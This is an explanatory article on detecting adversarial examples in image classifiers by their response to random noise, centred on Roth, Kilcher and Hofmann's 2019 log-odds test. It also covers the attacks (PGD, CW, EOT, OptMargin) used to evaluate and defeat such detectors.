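# Detecting adversarial examples by their response to random noise

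## Adversarial examples, logits and how a detector is scored

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. In a familiar example, a person sees the same cat in a photograph before and after the change, but the classifier's label switches from "cat" to "dog". Researchers demonstrated this on spam filters in 2004, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* by the US standards agency NIST (2025), and two groups independently showed how to do it to neural networks in 2013.

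Getting networks to label such inputs correctly proved difficult. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) reports that by 2017 several groups had instead turned to detection, which flags inputs that look tampered with but does not correct the classifier's mistakes. One family of detectors adds random noise to each input and measures how the classifier's output changes, on the premise that noise changes the output more for adversarial inputs than for ordinary ones.

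### From pixels to log-odds

An image classifier takes a list of numbers and returns one score per class. Much of the work on detection uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the input x is a list of 3,072 numbers, usually between 0 and 1. Other common collections are MNIST, which holds 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes.

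The raw scores are the logits. Write z_i(x) for the logit of class i. The predicted class y is simply the class with the largest logit. To get probabilities, the network applies the softmax function, which exponentiates every logit and divides by the total:

p_i(x) = exp(z_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(z_j(x))

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. The log-odds of class i against the predicted class y is the difference z_i(x) − z_y(x), which equals the natural logarithm of p_i / p_y. It is negative when class i is less probable than y and zero when the two are equally probable. The inputs where it is zero form the decision boundary between the two classes. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, built their detector, the log-odds test, on these log-odds.

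This invented example shows a three-class classifier run on a clean picture of a cat, then on the same picture with a little random noise η added.

| Class | Logit | Probability | Log-odds against cat | Logit with noise | Probability with noise | Log-odds with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4.0 | 87.6% | 0 | 3.4 | 74.3% | 0 |
| Dog | 2.0 | 11.8% | −2.0 | 2.3 | 24.7% | −1.1 |
| Truck | −1.0 | 0.6% | −5.0 | −0.9 | 1.0% | −4.3 |

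The label is "cat" both times, so a detector that used only labels would detect no change, even though the log-odds of dog rose by 0.9. The noise response is made up of such changes in log-odds.

Probabilities show the effect of noise less clearly than logits when the classifier is very sure. If the cat logit had been 24 instead of 4, the log-odds of dog would be −22. Noise could raise the log-odds by 5, and the probability of cat would still round to 100.0%.

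### How much the attacker may change

An attacker who could change an image without limit could easily fool the classifier, so papers set a limit ε on the size of the perturbation δ, the difference between the altered input and the original. An adversarial example is any input within this limit that the classifier gets wrong. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong label the attacker chose in advance.

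The size of δ has two standard definitions. The L∞ size is the largest change to any single number in the list. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the usual L∞ limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 (some papers write 0.031, or just 8). Under this limit the attacker may change all 3,072 values, but none by more than eight levels, about 3% of the range. The L2 size is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L2 limit lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot if the rest change little. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 1.74.

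These limits are a rather artificial convention. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that the limits match real threats badly, but defend them because they are well defined. They add that a system that fails under such limits will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too.

### Two attacks and where they stop

Both standard attacks use the gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels. The gradient shows, for each of the 3,072 values, whether a small increase would help or hurt the attack.

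*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the default attack. PGD needs a loss L, a number that grows as the classifier does worse. This is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class. The L∞ version works as follows.

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
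2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original or left the valid range.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with Π for the pulling back in step 4, each round computes

x_{k+1} = Π( x_k + α · sign(∇L(x_k)) )

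On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of two levels each for training, and twenty steps for their hardest test. That many steps is more than enough to fool an ordinary network. When Roth and colleagues ran PGD at 8/255 on a network that labelled 96.2% of clean test images correctly, its accuracy fell to 2.6%. The best-known countermeasure is adversarial training, which trains the network on PGD examples with their correct labels. In Mądry and colleagues' 2017 experiments, a network trained this way was 87.3% accurate on clean images and 45.8% accurate against the twenty-step attack.

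PGD does not stop when the label flips. The loss keeps growing as the true class's probability falls, so PGD keeps perturbing the input until it has run all its rounds. By then, the wrong class's logit is typically far above the true class's.

The CW attack, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced, turns the problem round. PGD fixes the distance and makes the mistake as bad as possible; CW fixes the mistake and makes the distance as small as possible. For a target class t, the L2 version minimises

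Σ_i δ_i² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ )

The first term is the squared distance. The function f measures how far the target class's logit is below the largest of the other logits, and the constant c balances the two terms. A binary search finds a c just large enough for the attack to work. Using logits matters because the gradient of a probability is tiny near the original image and grows enormously toward the decision boundary, so with probabilities no single c would work all the way from the image to the boundary.

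The parameter κ controls how confidently the network misclassifies the adversarial image. At κ = 0, the setting Carlini and Wagner used for their main attacks, f falls to zero once the target class's logit equals the largest of the other logits, and increasing it further doesn't lower f. Only the distance term then affects the optimization, and it moves the image back towards the original, so the image ends up just over the decision boundary.

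For the same cat picture with dog as the target, a minimum-distance CW attack might finish with logits of 3.10 for cat and 3.11 for dog, while PGD might finish with −8 for cat and 12 for dog. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes both endpoints as abnormal, because CW examples lie closer to the boundary than benign inputs do and PGD examples have higher confidence. But these endpoints result from the attacker's objective. If κ is set to 5, the CW attack has to continue until dog leads by 5, which is between the leads of 0.01 and 20 above.

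There is usually room to do so. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the L∞ version of the CW attack succeeded on every test image. With randomly chosen targets, it needed an average change of 0.013, or a little over three levels out of 255. The standard limit is eight levels, so more than half the allowance is left for other purposes.

### Gradients when the system is random

A detector that adds noise gives a slightly different answer each time, and so does its gradient. An attacker who computes the gradient for one noise draw learns how to beat that draw, which never comes back. Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with this by averaging. The attacker draws n noise samples η_1 to η_n, computes the gradient for each, and follows the mean:

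∇ E[L(x + η)] ≈ (1/n) · Σ_k ∇L(x + η_k)

Each step uses fresh samples, so it requires n gradient computations instead of one. The average of these gradients can then replace the ordinary gradient in PGD or CW.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, devised the method to make objects that a classifier mislabels when they are photographed from many angles. They made adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each with a random target label, and then rotated, shifted, rescaled, brightened or darkened them at random and added Gaussian noise. On average, the classifier gave the target label to 96.4% of the random versions. They also printed a plastic turtle that the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. So adversarial inputs can be stable under random disturbance if the attacker optimises for it, though a wider range of disturbances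 generally requires a larger perturbation.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its architecture and weights. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as knowing the training data but not the architecture.

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a survey by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), separates what an attacker knows about the classifier from what the attacker knows about the detector. An attacker may have every weight of the classifier and not know that a detector exists. When a paper reports success against "white-box attacks", the phrase may therefore cover only knowledge of the classifier. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with the defence in mind.

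Carlini and colleagues hold that only adaptive attacks are very informative. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a designer should assume the enemy knows how the system works. The principle still allows a defense to keep its random draws secret. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), the white-box attacker knows the distribution of the noise but not the particular draws, and EOT needs only the distribution.

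### Scoring a detector

Most detectors boil each input down to one number, for instance the largest shift in log-odds under noise, and flag the input if the number exceeds a threshold. Two rates describe the result. The definitions are those of *RAID* (2020), a paper on a different detector:

detection rate = flagged adversarial inputs / all adversarial inputs

false positive rate = flagged benign inputs / all benign inputs

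Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate. Researchers commonly run the detector on benign inputs alone and set the threshold so that, say, 1% of them score above it. The false positive rate then doesn't depend on the attack, but the detection rate is measured on a particular batch of adversarial inputs, and a different attack can produce any rate from zero to 100%.

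The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. A detector that guesses at random traces the diagonal. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

A detector can have a respectable area under the ROC curve and still be impractical. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) tests a detector that compares the classifier's output on an image with its output on a simplified copy. On MNIST the area was 0.995, and the chosen threshold caught 99.3% of adversarial images at a false positive rate of 1.7%. On CIFAR-10 the area was 0.871, and the chosen threshold caught 95.3% of adversarial images but also flagged 20.3% of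 benign ones. For this reason Carlini and Wagner, in their 2017 paper on detectors, asked authors to report at least the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate.

Even a 1% false positive rate may be far too high, because in most settings nearly all inputs are benign. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 images and 100 of them are adversarial. A detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate catches 99 of the 100, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 benign images. Fewer than 1% of the 10,098 flagged images are attacks. For real attacks to make up half of the alarms, the false positive rate would have to drop to about 0.01%. With the CIFAR-10 rates from the feature-squeezing paper, the same service would catch 95 attacks and raise more than 200,000 false alarms.

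## Why random noise was expected to expose adversarial inputs

Ordinary image classifiers tolerate random noise far better than perturbations of the same size chosen to fool them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues measured the gap on MNIST digits in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They trained three small networks and searched for the smallest perturbations that would fool each one. These averaged about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and every network mislabelled all the images made for it. Gaussian noise of the same size gave error rates of 2.2% to 2.6%, hardly above the 2.0% to 2.1% on clean images. Even when noise made the digits almost unreadable to a person, 51% of the labels were right.

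Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds. Noise-based detectors depend on a similar assumption, that a little noise would move an adversarial image back out of its pocket. The measurements do not establish this, because the noise was added to clean images, and a region that is hard to enter at random can be just as hard to leave.

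Early attempts to use random noise to undo adversarial attacks had mixed results. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, averaged a network's predictions over 20 noisy runs, hoping to move each image out of what they assumed was a small blind spot. With noise in the input and the hidden layers, a convolutional network recovered the right label for a little over 35% of adversarial digits and lost a little accuracy on clean ones. They concluded that the blind spots were in fact fairly large.

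*Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015) compared 125 adversarial images per classifier with their originals, adding 100 random draws of noise to each image at each noise level. The originals kept their labels much more reliably, but moving all the adversarial images out of the wrong class took considerably stronger noise than the perturbation that had put them there. A detector can still use this difference, since it only needs adversarial images to be less stable than benign ones. The remaining questions are where the difference comes from and whether an attacker can remove it.

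### Direction matters more than size

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the gap with a linear model. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each of n pixel values by a weight and adding the results. For simplicity, suppose every weight has magnitude m. An attacker who may change each value by ε raises the values with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. Each change raises the score by εm, for a total of εmn.

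Random changes of +ε or −ε mostly cancel. Their total effect averages zero, with a standard deviation of εm√n, so the attacker's changes have √n times the effect of typical random ones. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which makes √n about 55.

The cancellation also makes noise a poor substitute for adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an MNIST network with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step of size ε in every pixel. The network mislabelled 89.4% of the resulting images. Training with random ±ε noise only reduced the error to 86.2%, while training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%.

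Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved the square-root relationship in *Robustness of classifiers*. Let r be the L2 distance from an image to the nearest point of the decision boundary, and d the number of values in the image. For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary along a random direction is about √d · r with high probability, up to constants that do not depend on d. The result extends to curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough.

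If the nearest boundary to a CIFAR-10 image is at distance r = 0.2, random noise needs a length of roughly 11 to reach it. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of the image's d values has a length of about σ√d, so labels start to flip when σ is comparable to r, here 0.2 or about 51 levels out of 255.

The factor of 55 is a prediction for CIFAR-10 that Fawzi and colleagues did not measure directly. They instead searched for the smallest adversarial perturbation inside a random subspace of dimension m, where the theory predicts a factor of √(d/m). In four networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the measured averages stayed within 10% of the prediction down to m = d/100, where the factor is 10. The constants are looser for a single random direction, so the factor for an individual image may differ considerably from 55. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a 2020 review, similarly reports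 that in most random cross-sections of the input space, the boundary appears far from any typical image.

### Fragility depends on where the attack stops

A linear classifier also shows what happens when the noise starts from an adversarial image. Take two classes and a score w·x + b, where the weight vector w has length 1, so that the size of the score is the distance to the boundary. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. The score then changes by w·η, which is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, whatever the number of dimensions. The label flips if this change carries the score past zero:

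P(flip) = Φ(−distance / σ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With σ = 0.1, three images compare as follows.

| Image | Position | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.5 from the boundary, correct side | Φ(−5), about 1 in 3.5 million |
| Adversarial, attack stops early | 0.05 past the boundary | Φ(−0.5), about 31% |
| Adversarial, attack continues | 0.5 past the boundary | Φ(−5), about 1 in 3.5 million |

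If a detector classified 20 noisy copies of each image, it would typically get about six changed labels for the middle image and none for the other two. The third image is as stable as the benign one because the boundary is flat, so the formula depends only on an image's distance from the boundary and not on which side it lies. In this example, an adversarial image is fragile only if the attack stops close to the boundary.

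To make an adversarial input stable under noise, the attacker has to increase the perturbation from 0.55 to 1.0. If all 3,072 weights have the same magnitude, each value changes by about 4.6 levels instead of 2.5, still well inside the usual limit of eight. Such stability may also partly explain Gu and Rigazio's disappointing result. Their attack used a single setting for a whole dataset, and that setting was strong enough to fool the network on at least 99% of images, so it probably pushed many of them well past the boundary.

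Real networks are not linear, but the linear approximation is surprisingly good near clean images. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used the formula in reverse to calculate the distance to the decision boundary from the error rate in noise. If noise with σ = 0.1 makes a linear classifier wrong 1% of the time, the boundary is 0.23 away from the clean image, whereas a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away from the original.

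They then tested several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they compared the noise level that produced a 1% error rate with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. Most images fell close to the linear prediction. An adversarially trained network deviated most, with boundaries farther away than predicted. But these measurements started from clean images, and the boundary around an adversarial image may have a different shape.

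### Average shifts and curvature

Counting changed labels is only one way to use noise. A detector can also average the change in a logit over many noise draws, and this turns out to measure something else. For small noise, a Taylor expansion approximates the logit z of a smooth network by

z(x + η) ≈ z(x) + ∇z(x)·η + ½ ηᵀHη

where ∇z is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the logit curves. On average, the gradient term vanishes, because the noise is as likely to push up the slope as down it. In the last term, the products η_jη_k of noise in two different values also average to zero, while each η_j² averages to σ². Only the diagonal of H remains, and the sum of the diagonal is the trace:

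E[z(x + η)] − z(x) ≈ (σ²/2) · tr(H)

The same formula applies to log-odds, with the difference of the two logits' matrices in place of H.

For a linear model, H is zero, and so is the average shift. All three images in the table above have an average shift of exactly zero, including the one whose label flips 31% of the time. An image far from the boundary may never change its label and still have a large average shift. The PGD example from the previous section, where "dog" led "cat" by 20, could be one. Label-flip tests therefore mainly measure how close an image is to the boundary, while average-shift tests measure curvature.

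Slight curvature in each direction can still produce a large average shift, because the trace sums the curvature over all directions. For example, if σ = 0.1 and the second derivative averages 0.065 over the 3,072 pixel values, the trace is about 200 and the average shift is about 1.0. A shift of that size in the log-odds between two classes would multiply their odds by about 2.7.

The shift from a single noise draw has a standard deviation of about σ times the length of the gradient. With σ = 0.1 and a gradient of length 10, that would be 1.0, as large as the effect itself. Averaging 100 draws reduces it to 0.1.

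Adversarial images could plausibly have unusual curvature because an attack seeks a high logit for the wrong class. If it ends at a narrow peak, that logit falls in most directions, so the trace is negative and noise lowers the logit on average. Fawzi (2018) used a related quantity, the curvature of the decision boundary, to tell natural images from very slightly perturbed ones and to estimate the correct labels of the latter. But the Taylor formula doesn't require an adversarial image to be at a peak, and an attacker can look for an image where the wrong class has the highest logit and the logit surface is flat.

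The argument needs a correction for most image networks, which are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the network is linear as long as no unit switches on or off. Its logits are therefore piecewise linear. H is zero inside each piece, so the formula seems to give an average shift of zero.

The shift comes from noise that moves the input from one linear piece to another. When a unit's input is exactly at the switching point, noise with standard deviation s in that input raises the output by about 0.4s on average, because negative changes leave the output at zero and positive ones raise it. If the input starts three standard deviations below the switching point, the average rise is less than 0.0004s. The average shift in a piecewise-linear network therefore depends on how many units the noise can switch and how strongly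 they affect the logit. It measures curvature over a neighbourhood about as wide as the noise, whereas the Taylor formula uses the curvature at a single point.

Some evidence suggests that attacks move inputs into regions where the network's function bends sharply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counts the linear pieces along straight lines through the input space and finds significantly more of them towards a fast-gradient-sign example than in random directions. This contradicts the assumption behind Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, that the network is roughly linear between an image and its adversarial version. However, the paper counts pieces along the path to the adversarial example, while a detector's noise samples the area around the example itself.

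An attacker can also estimate the average response without sampling. *Network Moments* (2020) derives expressions for the mean and variance of a network's output under Gaussian noise and uses them to design Gaussian noise that fools the network.

### Voting over noisy copies

In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, Cao and Gong (2017) built a defence on the premise that adversarial images lie close to the boundary. They took an MNIST image of a zero and used CW attacks to make nine adversarial images, one for each of the other digits. Around each adversarial image they drew 10,000 random points, changing every pixel by up to 0.3. For most of the adversarial images, the network classified a majority of these points as zero.

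Region-based classification applies this observation by classifying 1,000 random points from a hypercube around the input and returning the most common label. This corrects labels instead of flagging inputs, but a detector could use the same vote and flag any input whose own label differs from the most common one. Later work on randomised smoothing derived provable guarantees from a similar vote.

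If the hypercube is too small, noisy copies of an adversarial image keep the wrong label, and if it is too large, benign images lose the right one. Cao and Gong chose the largest size that did not reduce accuracy on benign validation images, which was 0.3 in each direction for MNIST and 0.02 (about five pixel levels) for CIFAR-10. With the vote, accuracy on benign test images stayed at 99.4% on MNIST and 90.1% on CIFAR-10. The success rate of the targeted L2 CW attack at κ = 0 fell from 100% to 0.2% on MNIST and 2.6% on CIFAR-10.

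To explain these results, the boundary must bend around the adversarial image, as in the "adversarial cones" that Roth and colleagues later described. If the boundary were flat, symmetric noise around an image just past it would leave at least half of the noisy copies on the wrong side, so the original class could never win the vote. Minimum-distance attacks on real networks therefore seem to produce images that lie close to a sharply curved part of the boundary.

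Cao and Gong also tried to break their own defence. When they extended each CW perturbation further in the same direction, the best success rates were 64% on MNIST, with the perturbation doubled, and 85% on CIFAR-10, with it multiplied by 2.8. Raising the confidence parameter κ achieved 100% success on both datasets, but required 70% more distortion on MNIST and 100% more on CIFAR-10.

They objected that some of the high-confidence MNIST digits no longer looked like the original digit to a person, so the true success rate was lower. This objection is fair for MNIST but much less persuasive for CIFAR-10. The smallest successful perturbation for each CIFAR-10 image had an average L2 size of 0.26, compared with 0.18 for an undefended network and far below the usual limit of 1.74.

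He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, found a more economical attack, called OptMargin. Simply raising κ makes the network more confident about one image and leaves the stability of its neighbours to chance. OptMargin includes the neighbours in the objective and minimises

Σ_i δ_i² + c · Σ_k f(x + δ + v_k)

where f is the CW loss at κ = 0, in a version that accepts any wrong label. The sum over k covers 20 points. One is the adversarial image itself, and the other 19 are displaced from it in random directions at right angles to one another. The attack succeeds when the network mislabels all 20, and the random points that the defender draws will then probably get wrong labels as well.

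On CIFAR-10, the 19 displacements changed each value by eight levels on average, while the defender's noise changes it by about three, which gave the attack a margin of safety. He et al. tested the vote on 100 images from each dataset, using 100 noisy copies per input.

| Input | Correct on MNIST | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Average change on MNIST (scale 0 to 1) | Average change on CIFAR-10 (levels out of 255) |
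|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 99% | 93% | none | none |
| CW, κ = 0 | 95% | 71% | 0.073 | 0.82 |
| OptMargin | 1% | 5% | 0.158 | 1.13 |

The changes are root-mean-square averages over the pixel values. On CIFAR-10, stability required 37% more distortion, but the average change was still little more than one level. A CW attack at κ = 40 needed 2.86 levels. When the vote was combined with adversarial training, accuracy against OptMargin was only 10% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. OptMargin took up to eight minutes per image on a 2016 graphics card, but it used only 20 points, while the defender had to classify 100.

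OptMargin's adversarial images still differed from benign ones. He and colleagues measured how far they could move from each image in many random directions (1,000 for CIFAR-10) before the label changed. These distances were larger for OptMargin images than for ordinary CW images, but smaller than for benign images. A second classifier trained on this boundary information distinguished OptMargin images from benign ones with 90.4% accuracy. OptMargin was not designed to fool that classifier, and He and colleagues left open whether a better attack could also imitate the wider surroundings of benign images. In the linear example, an attack could do this by moving farther from the boundary.

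### Randomness inside the network

A detector can also add the randomness to the network itself. Feinman and colleagues used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units, and flagged an input if the output probabilities varied too much from run to run. In their 2017 study of detectors, Carlini and Wagner found that this method caught 75% of ordinary CW examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

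Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack added the detector's uncertainty score to the attacker's objective, but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting adversarial examples. The detector computes this score from probabilities instead of logits, so no value of the constant c worked well, and they dropped the score from the objective. They then fixed a sample of random dropout patterns, treated each as a separate network, and minimised the average CW loss over all of them, which approximates the expected loss under dropout. If every sampled network confidently gives the target label, a new one probably will too, so the variation between runs disappears even though the objective has no term for it.

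This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The average L2 distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, where people could almost notice it. On CIFAR-10 it rose fivefold to 1.1, which people could not notice. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken, and they thought randomisation was the most promising direction for further work.

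## The log-odds test of Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019)

The log-odds test also relies on randomness, but it adds noise to the image instead of the network and uses logits instead of probabilities. Roth and colleagues at ETH Zürich presented it at ICML in June 2019. The test leaves the classifier unchanged and needs only its logits. It flags an image if noise shrinks the predicted class's lead by an amount that would be unusually large for a benign image.

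### The procedure

For an image x that the classifier labels y, the detector works as follows.

1. Compute the logits of x, and from them the log-odds z_i(x) − z_y(x) of every other class i.
2. Add random noise η to x, compute the logits again, and subtract the old log-odds from the new ones. This gives the shift g_{y,i}(x, η) = [z_i(x + η) − z_y(x + η)] − [z_i(x) − z_y(x)].
3. Standardise each shift by subtracting μ_{y,i}, the mean shift for this pair of classes on benign images, and dividing by σ_{y,i}, the standard deviation.
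4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh noise and average the results. Call the average for class i the score s_i(x).
5. Flag the image if any score s_i(x) reaches its threshold τ_{y,i}.

The class y is always the label of the image without noise, even if some of the noisy copies get a different label. Averaging before standardising would give the same score, because μ and σ are constants for each pair.

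The test standardises the log-odds because some classes are easier to confuse than others. On ordinary pictures, noise might change the log-odds between cat and dog a good deal but hardly change those between cat and truck. Roth and colleagues therefore calculate a separate mean and standard deviation for every ordered pair of classes, using training images and many noise draws. They expect the mean to be slightly positive, since noise tends to make a classifier less certain of the right answer. CIFAR-10 has 90 ordered pairs, while ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, has 999,000.

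The standard deviation σ includes both variation between images and variation between noise draws. Averaging over many draws removes most of the variation between draws, so the final scores of benign images vary less than the individual standardised shifts. If each source contributes half of the variance, the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.7, and a threshold of 2 is nearly three standard deviations above their mean.

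A benign CIFAR-10 image can trigger a false alarm in any of nine comparisons, one for each class other than y. If each comparison had a false positive rate of 1%, the total could be as high as 9%. Many combinations of thresholds would keep the total low. Roth and colleagues chose the combination with the highest detection rate at a total false positive rate below 1%, measured on a held-out set of benign and adversarial images.

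This makes it hard to accept their description of the test as "completely attack agnostic". The formula contains no model of the attack, but the thresholds depend on the adversarial images in the held-out set. Roth and colleagues effectively concede this when they write that calibrating on L2 perturbations would probably improve their results against the CW attack.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A classifier labels a picture "cat", with a logit of 8 for cat and 5 for dog. The detector adds noise to the picture many times and averages the logits.

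| | Cat | Dog | Log-odds of dog against cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 8.0 | 5.0 | −3.0 |
| Average over noisy copies | 6.5 | 6.0 | −0.5 |
| Shift | −1.5 | +1.0 | +2.5 |

Suppose benign cat pictures have a mean shift of 0.4 towards dog, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The picture's shift of 2.5 then gives a score of (2.5 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 3.5. With a threshold of 2, the detector flags the picture, even though cat still leads on average after the noise.

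A benign picture with the same clean logits might have noisy averages of 7.8 for cat and 5.3 for dog. The shift is then 0.5 and the score about 0.2, so the picture passes. With a threshold of 2, the detector passes any picture whose average shift in raw logits is below 0.4 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.6.

The same scores can also supply a corrected label. The basic rule picks the class whose score exceeds its threshold by the most, and keeps the original label if no score reaches its threshold. If truck had a score of 2.9 and a threshold of 2.6 in the first picture, it would exceed its threshold by 0.3, but dog exceeds its own by 1.5, so the corrected label would be "dog".

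Roth and colleagues got better results by replacing this rule with logistic regression, especially when several scores were far above their thresholds. For each predicted class, they trained a small classifier that takes all the scores (nine on CIFAR-10) and returns the probable true class. The classifier runs only on images that the detector has flagged. Unlike the basic rule, it needs adversarial images for training, which they made with PGD.

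### Choosing the noise and paying for it

Roth and colleagues used uniform noise, Gaussian noise and Bernoulli noise, which takes one of two values at random. They tried each type at several sizes chosen on a logarithmic scale and drew 256 samples for every combination of type and size. The detector runs a separate test for each combination, using benign statistics computed for that combination, and flags an image if most of the tests are positive.

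With 256 draws, the sampling error of the average is one sixteenth of the standard deviation of a single draw. In the cat example, that is less than 0.04 for a typical benign image, compared with a shift of 2.5. Fewer draws would probably be enough. Roth and colleagues saw no large drop in performance when they used fewer samples and only the best combination of noise type and size, which made the test about ten times faster.

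The full version is slow because every noisy copy must go through the network. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the released code has two default settings, one with a single Gaussian source and the other with ten sources. Ten sources with 256 draws each would require 2,560 runs of the network to check one image, while a 20-step PGD attack can produce that image with 20 gradient computations. Calibration also requires noisy copies of the training images, which would take 128 million runs for all 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set, although the defender has to do this only once per network.

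### Why noise should favour the true class

The explanation in the 2019 paper starts from the last layer of the network. The layers before it turn the image into a list of features φ(x), and the last layer multiplies these by a weight vector w_i for each class:

z_i(x) = w_i · φ(x)

The log-odds between classes i and y are then (w_i − w_y) · φ(x), so they depend only on the features' component along the difference between the two weight vectors.

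If an attacker could change the features directly, the shortest way to raise class t above the true class c would be to move them along w_t − w_c, since any perpendicular movement would add distance without changing the log-odds.

Real attackers can only change pixels, so they use the gradient to find pixel changes that move the features in this direction. While the classifier is still sure of the true class, a gradient step on the usual cross-entropy loss for target t is the feature direction w_t − w_c multiplied by the transpose of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. Roth and colleagues point out that engineers use the same technique, the Jacobian transpose method, to work out how to turn a robot arm's joints to move its hand towards a given point.

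The test measures movement along the same lines. With the formula for the logits, the shift from step 2 becomes

g_{y,i}(x, η) = (w_i − w_y) · [φ(x + η) − φ(x)]

so a large positive shift towards class i means that noise has moved the features from the predicted class towards i. If i is the true class, the noise has undone part of the attack.

Roth and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10. Adversarial perturbations moved the features much farther than random noise of about the same length, and much farther along the weight-difference direction. When they added noise to the adversarial images, the features moved back towards the true class. They moved clearly farther than the features of natural images moved towards any class, even though the comparison used only the largest such movement for each natural image.

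The algebra explains the direction in which an attack moves the features. It doesn't explain why noise should move them back, because the same formulas hold for an adversarial image that is completely stable. For this, Roth and colleagues rely on a conjecture that common attacks find perturbations that "overfit to specifics" of the image. The order in which one adds the perturbation δ and the noise η makes no difference:

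(x + δ) + η = (x + η) + δ

Adding noise to an adversarial image is thus the same as applying its perturbation δ to a noisy copy of the original. If the attacker tuned δ to the exact pixels of the original, it may well be less effective on the noisy copy. But an attacker who uses EOT tunes δ to many noisy copies at once, and the conjecture then gives much less reason to expect a shift.

In the abstract, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann promise conditions that guarantee detection, but the paper's three propositions concern the best direction for an attack and how to approximate it. None of them gives a lower bound on the detection rate.

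### Adversarial cones

Roth and colleagues also mapped how the probability of the true class varies around adversarial images. They took planes through a natural image and its adversarial version, with one axis along the adversarial perturbation and the other along a random perpendicular direction, and averaged the probability over many such planes. The average was low in a wedge around the adversarial image and higher on both sides. They call this wedge an adversarial cone and describe the adversarial image as "surrounded" by the true class.

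The cone is narrow but long. In an experiment with an untargeted attack, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann extended the perturbation to ten times its length, and the probability of the true class stayed low. Random noise in thousands of dimensions is almost entirely perpendicular to any one direction, so it tends to move the image towards the sides of the cone.

Roth and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that adversarial images just lie close to a decision boundary, as in the linear example in the previous section. Using DeepFool, an attack that looks for the shortest path to any boundary, they found that adversarial images were farther from a boundary than natural ones, with an average L2 distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27. On the straight line from a natural image to its adversarial version, the label changed after 43% of the distance on average, so more than half of the perturbation lay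 beyond the boundary.

If the boundary were flat, these adversarial images would be more stable than the natural ones, and in a linear classifier the average shift would be zero for both. The large shifts must therefore come from curvature. This result applies to PGD, the paper's default attack. It provides little evidence about CW images made with κ = 0, which are designed to end just past the boundary.

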